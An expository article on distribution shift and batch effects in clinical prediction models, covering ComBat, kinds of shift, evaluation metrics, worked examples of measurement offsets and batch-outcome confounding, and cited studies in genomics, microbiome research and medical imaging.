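# Distribution shift, batch effects and the correction of new samples in prediction models

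## What distribution shift and batch effects are

Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the data used to train a prediction model and the data to which it is later applied. Batch effects are a common source of distribution shift. They are differences caused by how the data were measured, such as with a new machine or in another laboratory, rather than by the people or things under study. Either can make a good model perform badly even though the model hasn't changed. Genomics, microbiome research (the study of the microbes that live in and on the body) and medical imaging have dealt with the problem the longest.

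A prediction model, or predictor, is a function that takes a list of measured features, such as the activity of several thousand genes, and returns a predicted outcome, such as whether a cancer will come back. Researchers derive the function from a training set, a collection of samples with known outcomes, and then apply it to new samples whose outcomes they do not know. Genomics researchers often call such a function a genomic signature. According to Leek (2015), *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine*, these signatures usually predict survival time or response to therapy.

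PAM50, a well-known breast cancer signature, assigns a tumour to one of five molecular subtypes (Basal, Luminal A, Luminal B, Her2 and Normal) based on the expression (activity) of 50 genes. The subtypes are used in risk models that guide therapy, according to Veerla, Hohmann and colleagues (2023) in *Perturbation and stability of PAM50 subtyping in population-based primary invasive breast cancer*. Each subtype has a stored profile, the average expression of each of the 50 genes among tumours of that subtype. The test ranks the genes of a new tumour from least to most active, compares that ranking with the ranking in each stored profile, and reports the subtype whose ranking correlates best.

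Now suppose a second hospital adopts the test, and its laboratory uses another make of microarray, a chip that measures thousands of genes at once. If the new chip gave every gene a reading one unit higher, the ranking would not change. But chips differ gene by gene, reading some of the 50 genes too high and others too low, so a Luminal A tumour can end up closer to the Luminal B profile with no change in the tumour. *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction* (Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues, 2014) reports that MammaPrint, another breast cancer test, had this problem and needed retraining for a specific platform before it could enter clinical use.

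### Batches and batch effects

A batch is a group of samples measured under the same conditions, such as the same laboratory, date, machine, reagent or site. A batch effect is a systematic difference between batches caused by differences in those conditions. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2014), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, mention the technician who runs the experiment and the temperature and ozone level on the day. The processing date is the proxy for these conditions that laboratories most often have on record. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, add reagents, protocols and the measuring platform. Platforms can even produce different types of data. Microarrays report a continuous intensity, while RNA sequencing reports counts, many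 of them zero. In imaging, batch effects usually come from the scanner, its resolution and contrast settings, and the scanning protocol. Standardisation helps, but according to *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications*, a paper on clinical mass spectrometry, some batch effects usually remain even after laboratories have fixed every experimental setting they can.

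The most common mathematical description treats a batch effect as a change in level and in spread. Zhang and colleagues set it out for ComBat, a widely used correction method. The measured value of one gene in one sample is

*Y* = α + *X*β + γ + δε

Here α is the gene's overall level, and *X*β is the part of the reading that depends on the sample's known condition, such as tumour or healthy tissue. The batch effects are γ, which moves all the batch's readings of that gene up or down, and δ, which stretches or shrinks the random variation ε around the average. Both have a separate value for each gene in each batch, so a single adjustment to the whole chip cannot remove them. Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016), in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, consider this form too simple in many cases, because batches can also differ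 in how genes vary together.

Those three authors also define batch effects more broadly than most, including biological differences between the populations behind two batches, as long as these are unrelated to the outcome of interest. Under the narrower definition, which covers only measurement, such differences count as population shift. The distinction matters for correction because recalibrating a machine can in principle correct measurement differences, but not biological differences between patients.

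A batch effect does the most harm when it is correlated with the outcome in the training set, a problem called batch-outcome confounding. If a laboratory measures all the cancer samples in March and all the healthy controls in April, a model can learn to recognise the month instead of the disease.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe data with a joint distribution, P(*X*, *Y*), which gives the probability of observing particular features *X* together with a particular outcome *Y*. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines a shift as a difference in this joint distribution between training and test data. This definition reveals little about what causes a shift, so it helps to break the distribution into parts. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, do this by adding a third quantity,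 *Z*, for the patient's true physical state, which nobody observes directly. The features *X* are an imperfect measurement of *Z*.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement shift | The reading *X* that a given true state *Z* produces | Acquisition shift, domain shift |
| Population shift | How common the different true states *Z* are, and with them the features | Covariate shift |
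| Label shift | How common each outcome *Y* is, while samples with a given outcome look the same as before | Prevalence shift, target shift |
| Concept shift | The probability of the outcome *Y* for given features *X* | Annotation shift, where the labelling rules change |

Batch effects are measurement shift. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine and then used on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Measurement shift can also occur without a scanner. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models trained on body mass index recorded in a clinic and then used on the less accurate figures that patients report themselves.

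Population shift is, in theory, the mildest of the four. If the relation between features and outcome is the same everywhere, a model that has learned it remains valid for an older or sicker population. Castro and colleagues attach two conditions. The training set must include the kinds of people the model will later be used on, because its performance on other kinds isn't guaranteed. The model must also be flexible enough, because one that is too simple will fit best where the training data were densest and worse elsewhere.

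*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* gives an example of a large label shift. In the test data from Duke University, where the model was developed, 36 of 78 breast masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. The sites also differed in patients' ages, so this was not label shift alone. Under pure label shift, the measurements remain sound, but the model's probabilities become wrong. If a model trained on equal numbers of benign and malignant tumours gives a tumour a 50% probability of malignancy, the same measurements imply a probability of 10% in a clinic where one tumour in ten is malignant, because Bayes' rule replaces the original starting odds of 1 to 1 with odds of 1 to 9. Anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the model's output this way, but adjusting the gene readings or the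 images would be a mistake.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between features and outcome, is the hardest shift to repair. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) traces it, in cancer recurrence, to different standards of care between hospitals and to unrecorded influences, such as genomic alterations that are more common in one group of patients. Two patients can then match on every recorded feature and still face different risks. A change in how the outcome is defined has the same effect. When doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria, which rest on inflammation, with Sepsis-3, which rest on organ dysfunction, the same patient could receive a different label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that reweighting the training data or aligning the two datasets can often partly correct the other shifts,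 because something in the data stays stable. Under concept shift, neither remedy can guarantee that a model will work on the new data.

Different kinds of shift often occur together, and Butler and colleagues hold that such mixtures are more common than not in healthcare. The kinds are also hard to tell apart from the data alone. Butler and colleagues give the example of an invented sepsis model that works well at its home hospital but fails at another, where investigators see that the input data have a different distribution. The investigators take this for population shift and apply importance weighting, which gives more influence to training patients who resemble the new ones, but the model does not improve. The actual cause is that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different numbers at each, and the investigators should have calibrated the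 monitors instead.

The ambiguity affects every correction method that makes two datasets look alike. If a gene's measured expression is one unit higher on average at the second hospital, the chip may be the cause, and subtracting one unit is then right. But the hospital may instead treat more patients with the kind of tumour in which that gene is active, and then the subtraction removes information that is useful for prediction.

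### Why correction for prediction is a separate problem

Most batch correction methods originated in studies that compare known groups. For example, a researcher looking for genes that differ between tumour and healthy tissue knows which samples are which. The method can therefore estimate the differences between groups (*X*β in the formula above) together with the differences between batches (γ and δ), and remove only the batch differences.

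Parker and colleagues identify two problems with using this method for prediction. First, the outcome of a new sample is unknown, so there is no *X* to put into the formula and no *X*β to protect. Second, new samples may arrive one at a time. If a doctor sends a single biopsy to the laboratory, its reading cannot reveal the batch average, so there is no way to tell how much of a high value comes from the patient and how much from the day's reagents.

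When patients are grouped as they arrive, a patient's diagnosis can depend on who else is in the group. Patil and colleagues call this test set bias and demonstrated it with PAM50. They took 198 breast tumours, all measured on one type of microarray, rescaled the expression values to lie between 0 and 1 across the whole set, and recorded each tumour's subtype. They then drew random subsets of 2 to 120 patients, rescaled each subset on its own and classified the tumours again. Tumours changed subtype although their raw data had not changed, and in small subsets the agreement with the original results varied widely.

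Correcting new samples together with the training set provides many samples for comparison. But Zhang and colleagues explain that standard ComBat adjusts all batches towards a common average, so each delivery of new samples also alters the adjusted training data. The variance of each gene changes, genes near the threshold for inclusion in the signature move in or out, and the signature may need rebuilding. The hospital would in effect run a slightly different test each time, and results from an earlier trial of the test would no longer strictly apply.

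The training data and the model must therefore stay fixed while only the new samples are adjusted. Hornung, Causeur and colleagues (2016) call this add-on adjustment in *Improving cross-study prediction through addon batch effect adjustment and addon normalization*. The batch that stays unchanged, usually the training set, is called the reference batch. Most add-on methods need several new samples from the same batch at once, but frozen surrogate variable analysis, which Parker and colleagues propose, can correct a single sample. A correction method is worth using only if it beats the baseline of no correction, in which the model receives the new samples without any batch adjustment.

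### How to measure whether a model still works

Accuracy is the share of samples for which the model predicts the right outcome. It is easy to misread when almost all samples have the same outcome. In the collection with 447 malignant masses out of 449, a rule that calls every mass malignant has an accuracy of 99.6% but no diagnostic value.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random positive above a random negative; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the model ranks the samples. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an ovarian cancer model that has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but clinicians following the model would then advise against advanced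 surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

The Matthews correlation summarises all four kinds of result from a yes-or-no prediction, namely true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), in one number that reads like an ordinary correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If a rule puts every sample in one class, the formula divides by zero, and Hornung and colleagues set the value to 0.

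The C-index extends the AUC to outcomes that take time, such as relapse. It is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who relapsed first, counting only pairs where it is clear who did. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, report both measures for a breast cancer model they built on Dutch patients and tested on German ones. Its C-index was 0.67, which means it ordered patients by risk moderately well, and recurrences were 27% more frequent than it had predicted.

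The same shift can affect balanced accuracy and AUC very differently. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes a classifier that was applied to a new collection of smartphone photographs with a different mix of diagnoses. Balanced accuracy, the share of each diagnosis's cases that the model gets right, averaged over diagnoses, fell by 14.6 percentage points, while the AUC fell by only 0.046. This can happen when the scores still put lesions in roughly the right order but the cut-offs between diagnoses no longer fit. Recalibration might then recover much of the lost balanced accuracy.

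The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure. In cross-validation, researchers split the training set into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The parts usually come from the same batches, so cross-validation may not reveal a batch effect that will worsen the model's predictions elsewhere. An external test applies the model, without refitting, to samples from a batch, study or site that took no part in training.

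Hornung and colleagues gathered 34 gene-expression datasets, all from the same type of microarray, and trained models to predict whether a sample came from a man or a woman. Predicting sex has no clinical use, but its signal in gene expression is so strong that prediction should be nearly perfect in any laboratory. Cross-validation within a dataset gave error rates close to zero, but the error rates were much higher when models trained on one study classified samples from another.

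## How a measurement offset changes a model's predictions

The ComBat formula has two batch terms, the offset γ and the spread factor δ. If δ is 1, each feature is measured too high or too low by a fixed amount throughout the batch. How much this harms predictions depends on the type of model and the size of the offset.

### The shift in a linear score

Many predictors compute a linear score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. If *x* is the list of features and *w* the list of weights, the score is *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … In a batch with offsets γ, the score becomes

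*w*·(*x* + γ) = *w*·*x* + *w*·γ

The extra term *w*·γ does not depend on *x*, so every sample in the batch moves by the same amount.

If a score subtracts gene B from gene A and gives gene C a weight of zero, it doesn't change when a new chip reads A and B two units too high, or when the chip misreads C by 50 units. But if the chip reads A one unit too high and B one unit too low, every score rises by two. Only the part of the offset γ that points along the weight vector *w* changes the score. The same model can therefore make sound predictions for two batches that look far apart on a plot of all the genes, while a small offset along *w* can ruin its predictions.

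When a score combines many genes, the effect of the offsets depends heavily on whether they push it in the same direction. Suppose a score adds up 100 genes with equal weight, and each gene varies independently between patients with a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of 10. If sick patients average 0.2 higher than healthy ones on every gene, their average score is 20 points higher. Offsets of 0.5 with random signs would typically shift the score by about 5 points, a quarter of that gap. Offsets of +0.5 on every gene would raise it by 50 points, and nearly every healthy patient in the new batch would outscore the typical sick patient in the training set.

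A laboratory can measure the shift in the score by running the same samples again. In *Improving lung cancer risk stratification leveraging whole transcriptome RNA sequencing*, researchers resequenced 71 training samples with two manufacturing lots of a key reagent. For each lot, they fitted a straight line relating the new scores to the original ones and estimated the shift and the "rotation", or change in slope. Because the samples were the same, any systematic difference in score had to come from the laboratory.

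### Why thresholds fail before ranking

Suppose that a model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both healthy and sick patients, with mean 0 in the healthy and mean 2 in the sick. The two groups are equally common, and the model calls a patient sick if the score exceeds 1, the midpoint between the means. Its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it calls sick), specificity (the share of healthy patients it calls healthy) and accuracy are all 84.1%.

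If a new machine adds 1 to every score, healthy patients' scores centre on the threshold, so half of them get a false alarm and specificity falls to 50%. Sensitivity rises to 97.7% because sick patients' scores move further above the threshold. Accuracy drops to 73.9%. An offset of −1 would lower accuracy by the same amount, but the model would then miss half of the sick patients.

The AUC within the new batch doesn't change. For two normal distributions it is

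AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores of sick and healthy patients, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The offset adds the same amount to μ₁ and μ₀ and cancels. The AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 with or without it.

Ranking does get worse when shifted and unshifted samples are mixed. If the offset of 1 affects half of the sick patients' samples and half of the healthy patients' samples, then in a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient, it is equally likely to affect both, neither, only the sick patient or only the healthy one. When it affects both or neither, the gap between their means is 2 and the model ranks them correctly 92% of the time. When it affects only the sick patient, the gap is 3 and the model is correct 98% of the time. When it affects only the healthy patient,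 the gap is 1 and the model is correct 76% of the time. Averaging the four cases gives a pooled AUC of about 0.90.

| Offset | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC within the batch | AUC if half the samples carry the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 57.9% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
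| 4 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.92 | 0.73 |

A constant offset therefore makes classification at a fixed threshold less accurate well before it disrupts the ranking. If every sample in a batch is shifted, raising the threshold by the size of the offset corrects the error. For the half-and-half mixture with an offset of 1, the best single threshold is 1.5, which brings accuracy back to only 81.2%.

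The offset makes the model's calibration wrong as well as its threshold. In this example the correct log-odds of disease are 2*x* − 2, where *x* is the score without the offset. An offset of 1 adds 2 to the predicted log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds by about 7.4. The model would predict a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk is 12%.

In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (2019), Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a logistic regression with one predictor. They built the model on 2,000 patients and tested it on another 2,000, repeating the test 10,000 times per setting. Adding 0.25 standard deviations to the predictor in the test data left the AUC at 0.70 but made the model overstate the odds of the outcome by about 17%. The AUC stays the same only if sick and healthy patients have the same offset, because a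 different offset in each group changes the gap between them and therefore the ranking of patients.

### Thresholds on real scanners

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a neural network to detect breast cancer. They set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, and tested it on images from three other manufacturers' scanners. The AUC did not drop much on any of the three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially.

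The worst case was an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295. The team then remapped the scores to match the distribution of scores from the Hologic scanner, which assumes that cancer is about equally common in the two sets of patients. Youden's index rose to 0.651. Remapping keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot change the AUC, and the whole improvement came from making the old threshold suitable for the scores again. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities, fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the Hologic images.

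On the Siemens and GE scanners, the remapping restored the balance but barely changed Youden's index (0.599 to 0.594 and 0.644 to 0.640). The table row for an offset of 0.5 suggests that this is because a small shift near the best threshold mostly trades missed cases for false alarms. A summary measure can therefore look good while many more people receive a wrong result.

Google's mammography system had a similar problem in the British screening programme. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on historical mammograms. But the team had set the thresholds on older data, mostly from 2016, and the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared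 with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The scanner probably explains part of the excess. In the historical data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in how human readers worked and in the mix of cases.

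A measurement offset can also move a value across a threshold in a clinical guideline. The Fleischner guidelines decide the follow-up of a lung nodule largely by its size. According to *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026), changing the reconstruction kernel (the filter that turns raw CT data into an image) can alter the measured size enough to change the recommendation. The software still finds the nodule, so there is no missed detection to alert the radiologist.

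### Changes in spread and noise

In the ComBat formula, the factor δ scales the random variation within each group but not the gap between the groups. With δ = 2 in the worked example, the means stay at 0 and 2 while the standard deviation doubles. The AUC falls to 0.76 and accuracy to 69.1%. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the midpoint is still the best one. The model also becomes overconfident, because the correct log-odds are a quarter of those it outputs.

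A machine that stretches the whole scale, including the gap between the groups, is less of a problem. For example, reporting a single measurement in different units leaves the patients in the same order, so rescaling the threshold corrects the predictions.

Luijken and colleagues also varied the random error in the measurement. When the test data were noisier than the training data, the AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the calibration slope was 0.38. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the predicted probabilities are too extreme. When the test data were more precise than the training data, the AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the slope was about 3.1, so the predictions were not nearly extreme enough. The effects were smaller in a model with a second predictor measured the same way throughout.

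### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

The result that an offset leaves ranking within a batch intact holds for linear scores. It does not hold for every kind of model.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new sample the most common outcome among the training samples closest to it. If *z* is a training sample, the squared distance from the shifted new sample is

‖*x* + γ − *z*‖² = ‖*x* − *z*‖² − 2γ·*z* + terms without *z*

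The terms without *z* are the same for every training sample and don't affect which one is nearest. The term −2γ·*z* does, because it reduces the distance to training samples that lie in the direction of the offset. Suppose only gene A is related to the disease and the new chip reads gene B far too high. A linear model with no weight on B is unaffected. The nearest-neighbour method will pick training patients with unusually high values of B, and with a large enough offset it picks the same few patients for every new sample, so the ranking is lost as well.

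A decision tree splits samples by comparing one feature at a time with a cut-off. An offset has no effect on a prediction until it moves a reading across a cut-off, and then the prediction jumps. In the worked example, a tree with a single cut-off at 1 gives only two possible answers, so its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The AUC is 0.84 without an offset, 0.74 with an offset of 1 and 0.50 with an offset of 4. The measurement itself still has an AUC of 0.92, but the tree uses only which side of the cut-off each reading falls on.

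A random forest averages many trees with different cut-offs, so its predictions degrade more gradually than a single tree's. But all the cut-offs lie within the range of the training data. If an offset pushes every feature outside that range, all the samples in the batch follow the same path through each tree and receive the same score.

### The 2024 metagenomic simulation

In metagenomic studies, researchers sequence the microbial DNA in a sample and count the reads (sequenced fragments) from each species. In *Comparison of the effectiveness of different normalization methods*, Wang, Sun and Luan (2024) tested how 22 ways of normalising these counts affect disease prediction in a new dataset, and one of their simulations isolates the batch effect.

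In one simulation, researchers generated a training set and a test set from the same Austrian gut microbiome data, each with 50 cases, 50 controls and a million reads per sample. Ten species differed between cases and controls by a factor of 1.02, 1.04 or 1.06, five being more common in cases and five rarer. The researchers then applied a batch effect to the training set only, following the ComBat model, with a severity of 0, 500 or 1,000 for the mean of each species and 1, 2 or 4 for its variance. They trained a random forest on the normalised training set and measured its AUC on the test set, averaging over 100 runs.

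With the weakest disease signal and no change in variance, the AUC under the scaling methods fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5, which is chance, when the batch means shifted. These methods divide all the counts in a sample by one number, such as the total, so they cannot undo an addition. If a batch adds 500 reads to every species, a species with 20 reads goes to 520 and one with 20,000 goes to 20,500, and no single divisor restores both. Taking logarithms did not help either, because a tree's splits depend only on the order of a feature's values, which the logarithm keeps the same.

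The AUC stayed near 0.7 under standardising (subtracting each species' mean and dividing by its standard deviation), under methods that replace counts with ranks, and under all six batch-correction methods. Almost all of these adjust each species separately across samples, so they can remove a shift in its level. The exception is quantile normalisation, a batch-correction method that ranks the species within each sample and gives every sample the same set of values in that order. Adding the same number of reads to every species doesn't change the order. Raising the variance severity from 1 to 4 lowered every method's AUC by about 0.1, as expected if the extra noise hid part of the signal. With the strongest disease signal, most methods still scored above 0.9 at severity 4.

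A good AUC did not guarantee accurate classification at a fixed threshold. With ComBat, the AUC was maintained under the shifted means, but accuracy at the threshold of 0.5 was lower than with the other batch-correction methods. In another simulation, in which the training and test populations had different gut microbes, standardising and two rank-based methods improved the AUC, but accuracy stayed around 0.5 because the forest classified almost everyone as diseased.

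The design favours correction in several ways. The 100 new samples arrived as a group, half cases and half controls like the training set, so a difference in averages could come only from the batch or from chance. A real group of new patients may have a different mix, and a single patient has no group average. The offsets had a variance of only 0.01 around their mean, so they were almost identical for every species, whereas real batch effects differ from feature to feature. All 22 options normalised the data in some way, so there was no baseline of raw counts. The only model was a random forest. By the algebra above, a linear score on unscaled counts would have kept its AUC under a constant offset, so the fall to 0.5 reflects the choice of model as well as the batch effect.

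The differences between methods are smaller in real data. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested models on pairs drawn from eight colorectal cancer datasets, with 1,260 samples in all. Batch-correction methods ranked highest on average, but no method raised the AUC consistently. In *Evaluation of normalization methods for predicting quantitative phenotypes in metagenomic data analysis*, Wang and Luan (2024) repeated the simulation for numerical outcomes. Shifted means again harmed predictions more than changed variances did, but the choice of method made little difference to the prediction error. It made no significant difference when they predicted body mass index across 31 real datasets. In *Benchmarking and optimizing microbiome-based bioinformatics workflow for non-invasive detection of intestinal tumors*, the batch-correction methods ComBat and limma raised the cross-validated AUC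 from 0.64 to 0.69 in one prediction task but gave no significant advantage in the others.

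## When batch and outcome are correlated in the training data

In the examples so far, the offset was unrelated to the outcome. The model had learned its weights from features that are related to the disease, and its predictions got worse only because the readings shifted. Batch-outcome confounding harms the model during training, by changing which features receive weight.

### How a model learns the batch

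In the earlier example, a laboratory measures all its cancer patients in March and all its healthy controls in April. For one gene, let β be the true average difference between patients and controls, and let Δ be the amount by which the March readings exceed the April readings for technical reasons. The training data show a difference of β + Δ. This difference is the same for a gene with β = 2 and Δ = 0 as for a gene with β = 0 and Δ = 2, so it gives a training algorithm no basis for favoring one gene over the other.

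In a hypothetical dataset, all patients were measured in March and all controls in April. The model uses ten genes that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. One is 2 units higher in patients, and the other nine are unrelated to cancer but read 2 units higher in March. Since all ten differ by 2 units between the groups, the model adds them up with equal weight. Controls average 0 points and patients 20, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so a threshold of 10 gives an accuracy of 99.9%. Cross-validation gives about the same figure, because the held-out patients were also measured in March and the held-out controls in April.

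The laboratory then uses the model on new people, half of them with cancer, while the machine still reads as it did in March. The nine genes add 18 points to everyone's score. Healthy people now average 18 and patients 20, so the model classifies nearly everyone as sick and its accuracy is 50%. Its AUC is 0.67, because the nine genes add only noise to the ranking. The one informative gene alone would have given an accuracy of 84% and an AUC of 0.92.

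Correcting the new samples recovers only part of this loss. A perfect correction would move the nine genes to the midpoint between their March and April levels, and the threshold would fit again. But accuracy would rise only to 62%, because add-on correction does not change the model and the nine genes keep their weights.

Most studies are less extreme. If the laboratory measures a share *p* of the patients and a share *q* of the controls in March, and the rest in April, the average difference between the groups is β + (*p* − *q*)Δ. The batch term disappears when the shares are equal. If the laboratory measures 90% of the patients and 10% of the controls in March, the difference is β + 0.8Δ.

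### Parker and Leek's experiments

In *The practical effect of batch on genomic prediction* (2012), Parker and Leek tested how much a correlation between batch and outcome matters in real gene-expression data. They used two public breast cancer studies, one of 286 tumours and one of 99, both measured on the same type of microarray. The outcome was whether the tumour was positive or negative for the oestrogen receptor (ER), which is much easier to predict than whether the cancer will spread. They took each array's processing date from the raw data files and treated clusters of dates as batches. They used two batches from each study, with 102 and 87 tumours in the larger study and 34 and 38 in the smaller.

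They first drew training and test sets with the same mix of ER-positive and ER-negative tumours from each batch, so that batch and outcome were uncorrelated. In the within-batch design, the training and test tumours came from one batch. In the between-batch design, the model trained on one batch and classified tumours from the other, and in the pooled design both sets mixed the two batches. They repeated every design 100 times with three classifiers. PAM assigns a tumour to the class with the most similar average profile. The lasso is a regression that keeps some genes and gives the rest a weight of zero. Top-scoring pairs classifies a tumour using only which gene in a pair is more active. They also compared two ways of preprocessing the arrays. RMA normalises a group of arrays together, and fRMA normalises each array by itself using information from earlier studies.

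| Median accuracy (%) | Larger study: within | Between | Pooled | Smaller study: within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, RMA | 81 | 81 | 81 | 94 | 88 | 94 |
| Lasso, fRMA | 81 | 83 | 84 | 94 | 89 | 94 |
| Top-scoring pairs, RMA | 79 | 77 | 77 | 88 | 82 | 88 |
| Top-scoring pairs, fRMA | 79 | 79 | 79 | 88 | 82 | 88 |
| PAM, RMA | 88 | 86 | 86 | 94 | 89 | 94 |
| PAM, fRMA | 88 | 88 | 87 | 94 | 94 | 94 |

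Median accuracy was at most 6 percentage points lower between batches than within a batch, and sometimes no lower. However, each test set held only half as many tumours as the smaller batch. In the smaller study that was 17 tumours, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 6 points, and the experiment was too small to distinguish a small loss from none. The two batches in each comparison also came from the same study and the same type of chip. Losses between hospitals can be larger, as Hornung and colleagues found when they predicted sex across studies.

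Parker and Leek then made batch and outcome perfectly confounded. Using the larger study, they trained PAM and top-scoring pairs on ER-negative tumours from batch A and ER-positive tumours from batch B, and tested them on both tumour types from both batches. Overall accuracy was lower than in the unconfounded designs. The models did best on the two combinations they had trained on, and substantially worse on ER-positive tumours from batch A and ER-negative tumours from batch B. A model that had learned only the biology would not show this difference. An ER-positive tumour from batch A has the technical profile that the model has learned to associate with ER-negative tumours, so its technical profile and its biology point to different predictions. RMA and fRMA gave very similar results, so neither normalisation method removed the problem.

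Next they tried dropping the features most affected by batch. For each of the 22,283 probe sets on the chip (groups of probes that measure the same gene), they fitted a regression of expression on batch and outcome. They then removed the probe sets with the strongest evidence of a batch effect, from 10% up to 60% of the chip. In the larger study, accuracy under perfect confounding improved consistently as they removed more. Top-scoring pairs gained the most and reached PAM's accuracy. In the smaller study the gain was slight and appeared in only three of the four combinations of classifier and preprocessing. Batch effects there were about as strong as the effect of ER status, but in the larger study they were stronger.

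This remedy does not work in a fully confounded study, because the regression can separate batch from outcome only if the data include both kinds of tumour from the same batch. A list of affected probes from another study would not help either. When Parker and Leek marked the 60% of probe sets most affected by batch in each of two studies, 36% of all probe sets were on both lists, the same overlap expected from two random lists. Nor could they predict the affected probes from their DNA sequence. Across 262 other microarray studies, sequence explained at most 15% of the variation in how strongly batch affected a probe.

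### Why cross-validation doesn't reveal it

In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) measured the gap between cross-validated error and true error. They drew samples from the gene-expression data of a colon cancer trial and split them into two groups with no true differences in gene expression. They added a batch effect to the training data and varied its overlap with the groups from none to complete. They trained four kinds of classifier (random forests, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and logistic regression) and tested them on independent data without a batch effect.

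Since there was nothing to learn, the true error was about 50% at every level of confounding. The cross-validated error was close to 50% only when batch and group were unrelated. It fell as the confounding grew and reached 0 when the confounding was complete, so a test no better than chance would have appeared perfect.

Soneson and colleagues then applied ComBat to the whole training set before cross-validation, including the group labels in its formula so that it would preserve real differences between the groups. With intermediate or strong confounding, the cross-validated error was still too low. ComBat had treated the part of the batch effect that coincided with the groups as a group difference and preserved it.

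When batch and group are completely confounded, the group labels duplicate the batch labels, so ComBat cannot include them as a covariate. ComBat then makes the average of every gene equal in the two groups, and the cross-validated error was far too high. Suppose 20 patients average exactly 0 on some gene after correction, as the controls do. If the 15 used for training average +0.1, the 5 left out must average −0.3. A model that learns that patients have high values will then tend to misclassify the left-out patients. *Metabolic-inflammatory heterogeneity in PCOS assisted reproduction*, a 2026 review of fertility research, lists batch correction before data splitting among the steps that let information from the validation samples influence a model. Such leakage usually makes a model look better than it is, but here it made the model look worse.

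When some genes did differ between the groups and confounding was low, correcting the training set with ComBat produced better classifiers, with more truly informative genes in them, and cross-validation estimated their error well. With extensive confounding, the error estimates were badly biased with or without ComBat. A test that examined one gene at a time picked more batch-related genes than the lasso did. Soneson and colleagues suggest that this is because the lasso weighs all genes together and tends to keep those that are relatively uncorrelated with each other.

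In *MALDI-TOF/MS Serum Spectral Profiling for Breast Cancer Discrimination*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) used mass spectrometry on serum from 20 breast cancer patients and 20 comparison samples. They measured all the cancer samples on 7 August, and the comparison samples partly on that day, on a different plate, and partly on 12 August. The cancer model had a cross-validated AUC of 0.978. A classifier trained to tell the comparison samples from the two days apart reached an AUC of 0.970, although neither set contained breast cancer. When they trained the cancer model on one combination of batches and tested it on the other, the AUC was 1.00 in one direction and 0.64 in the other.

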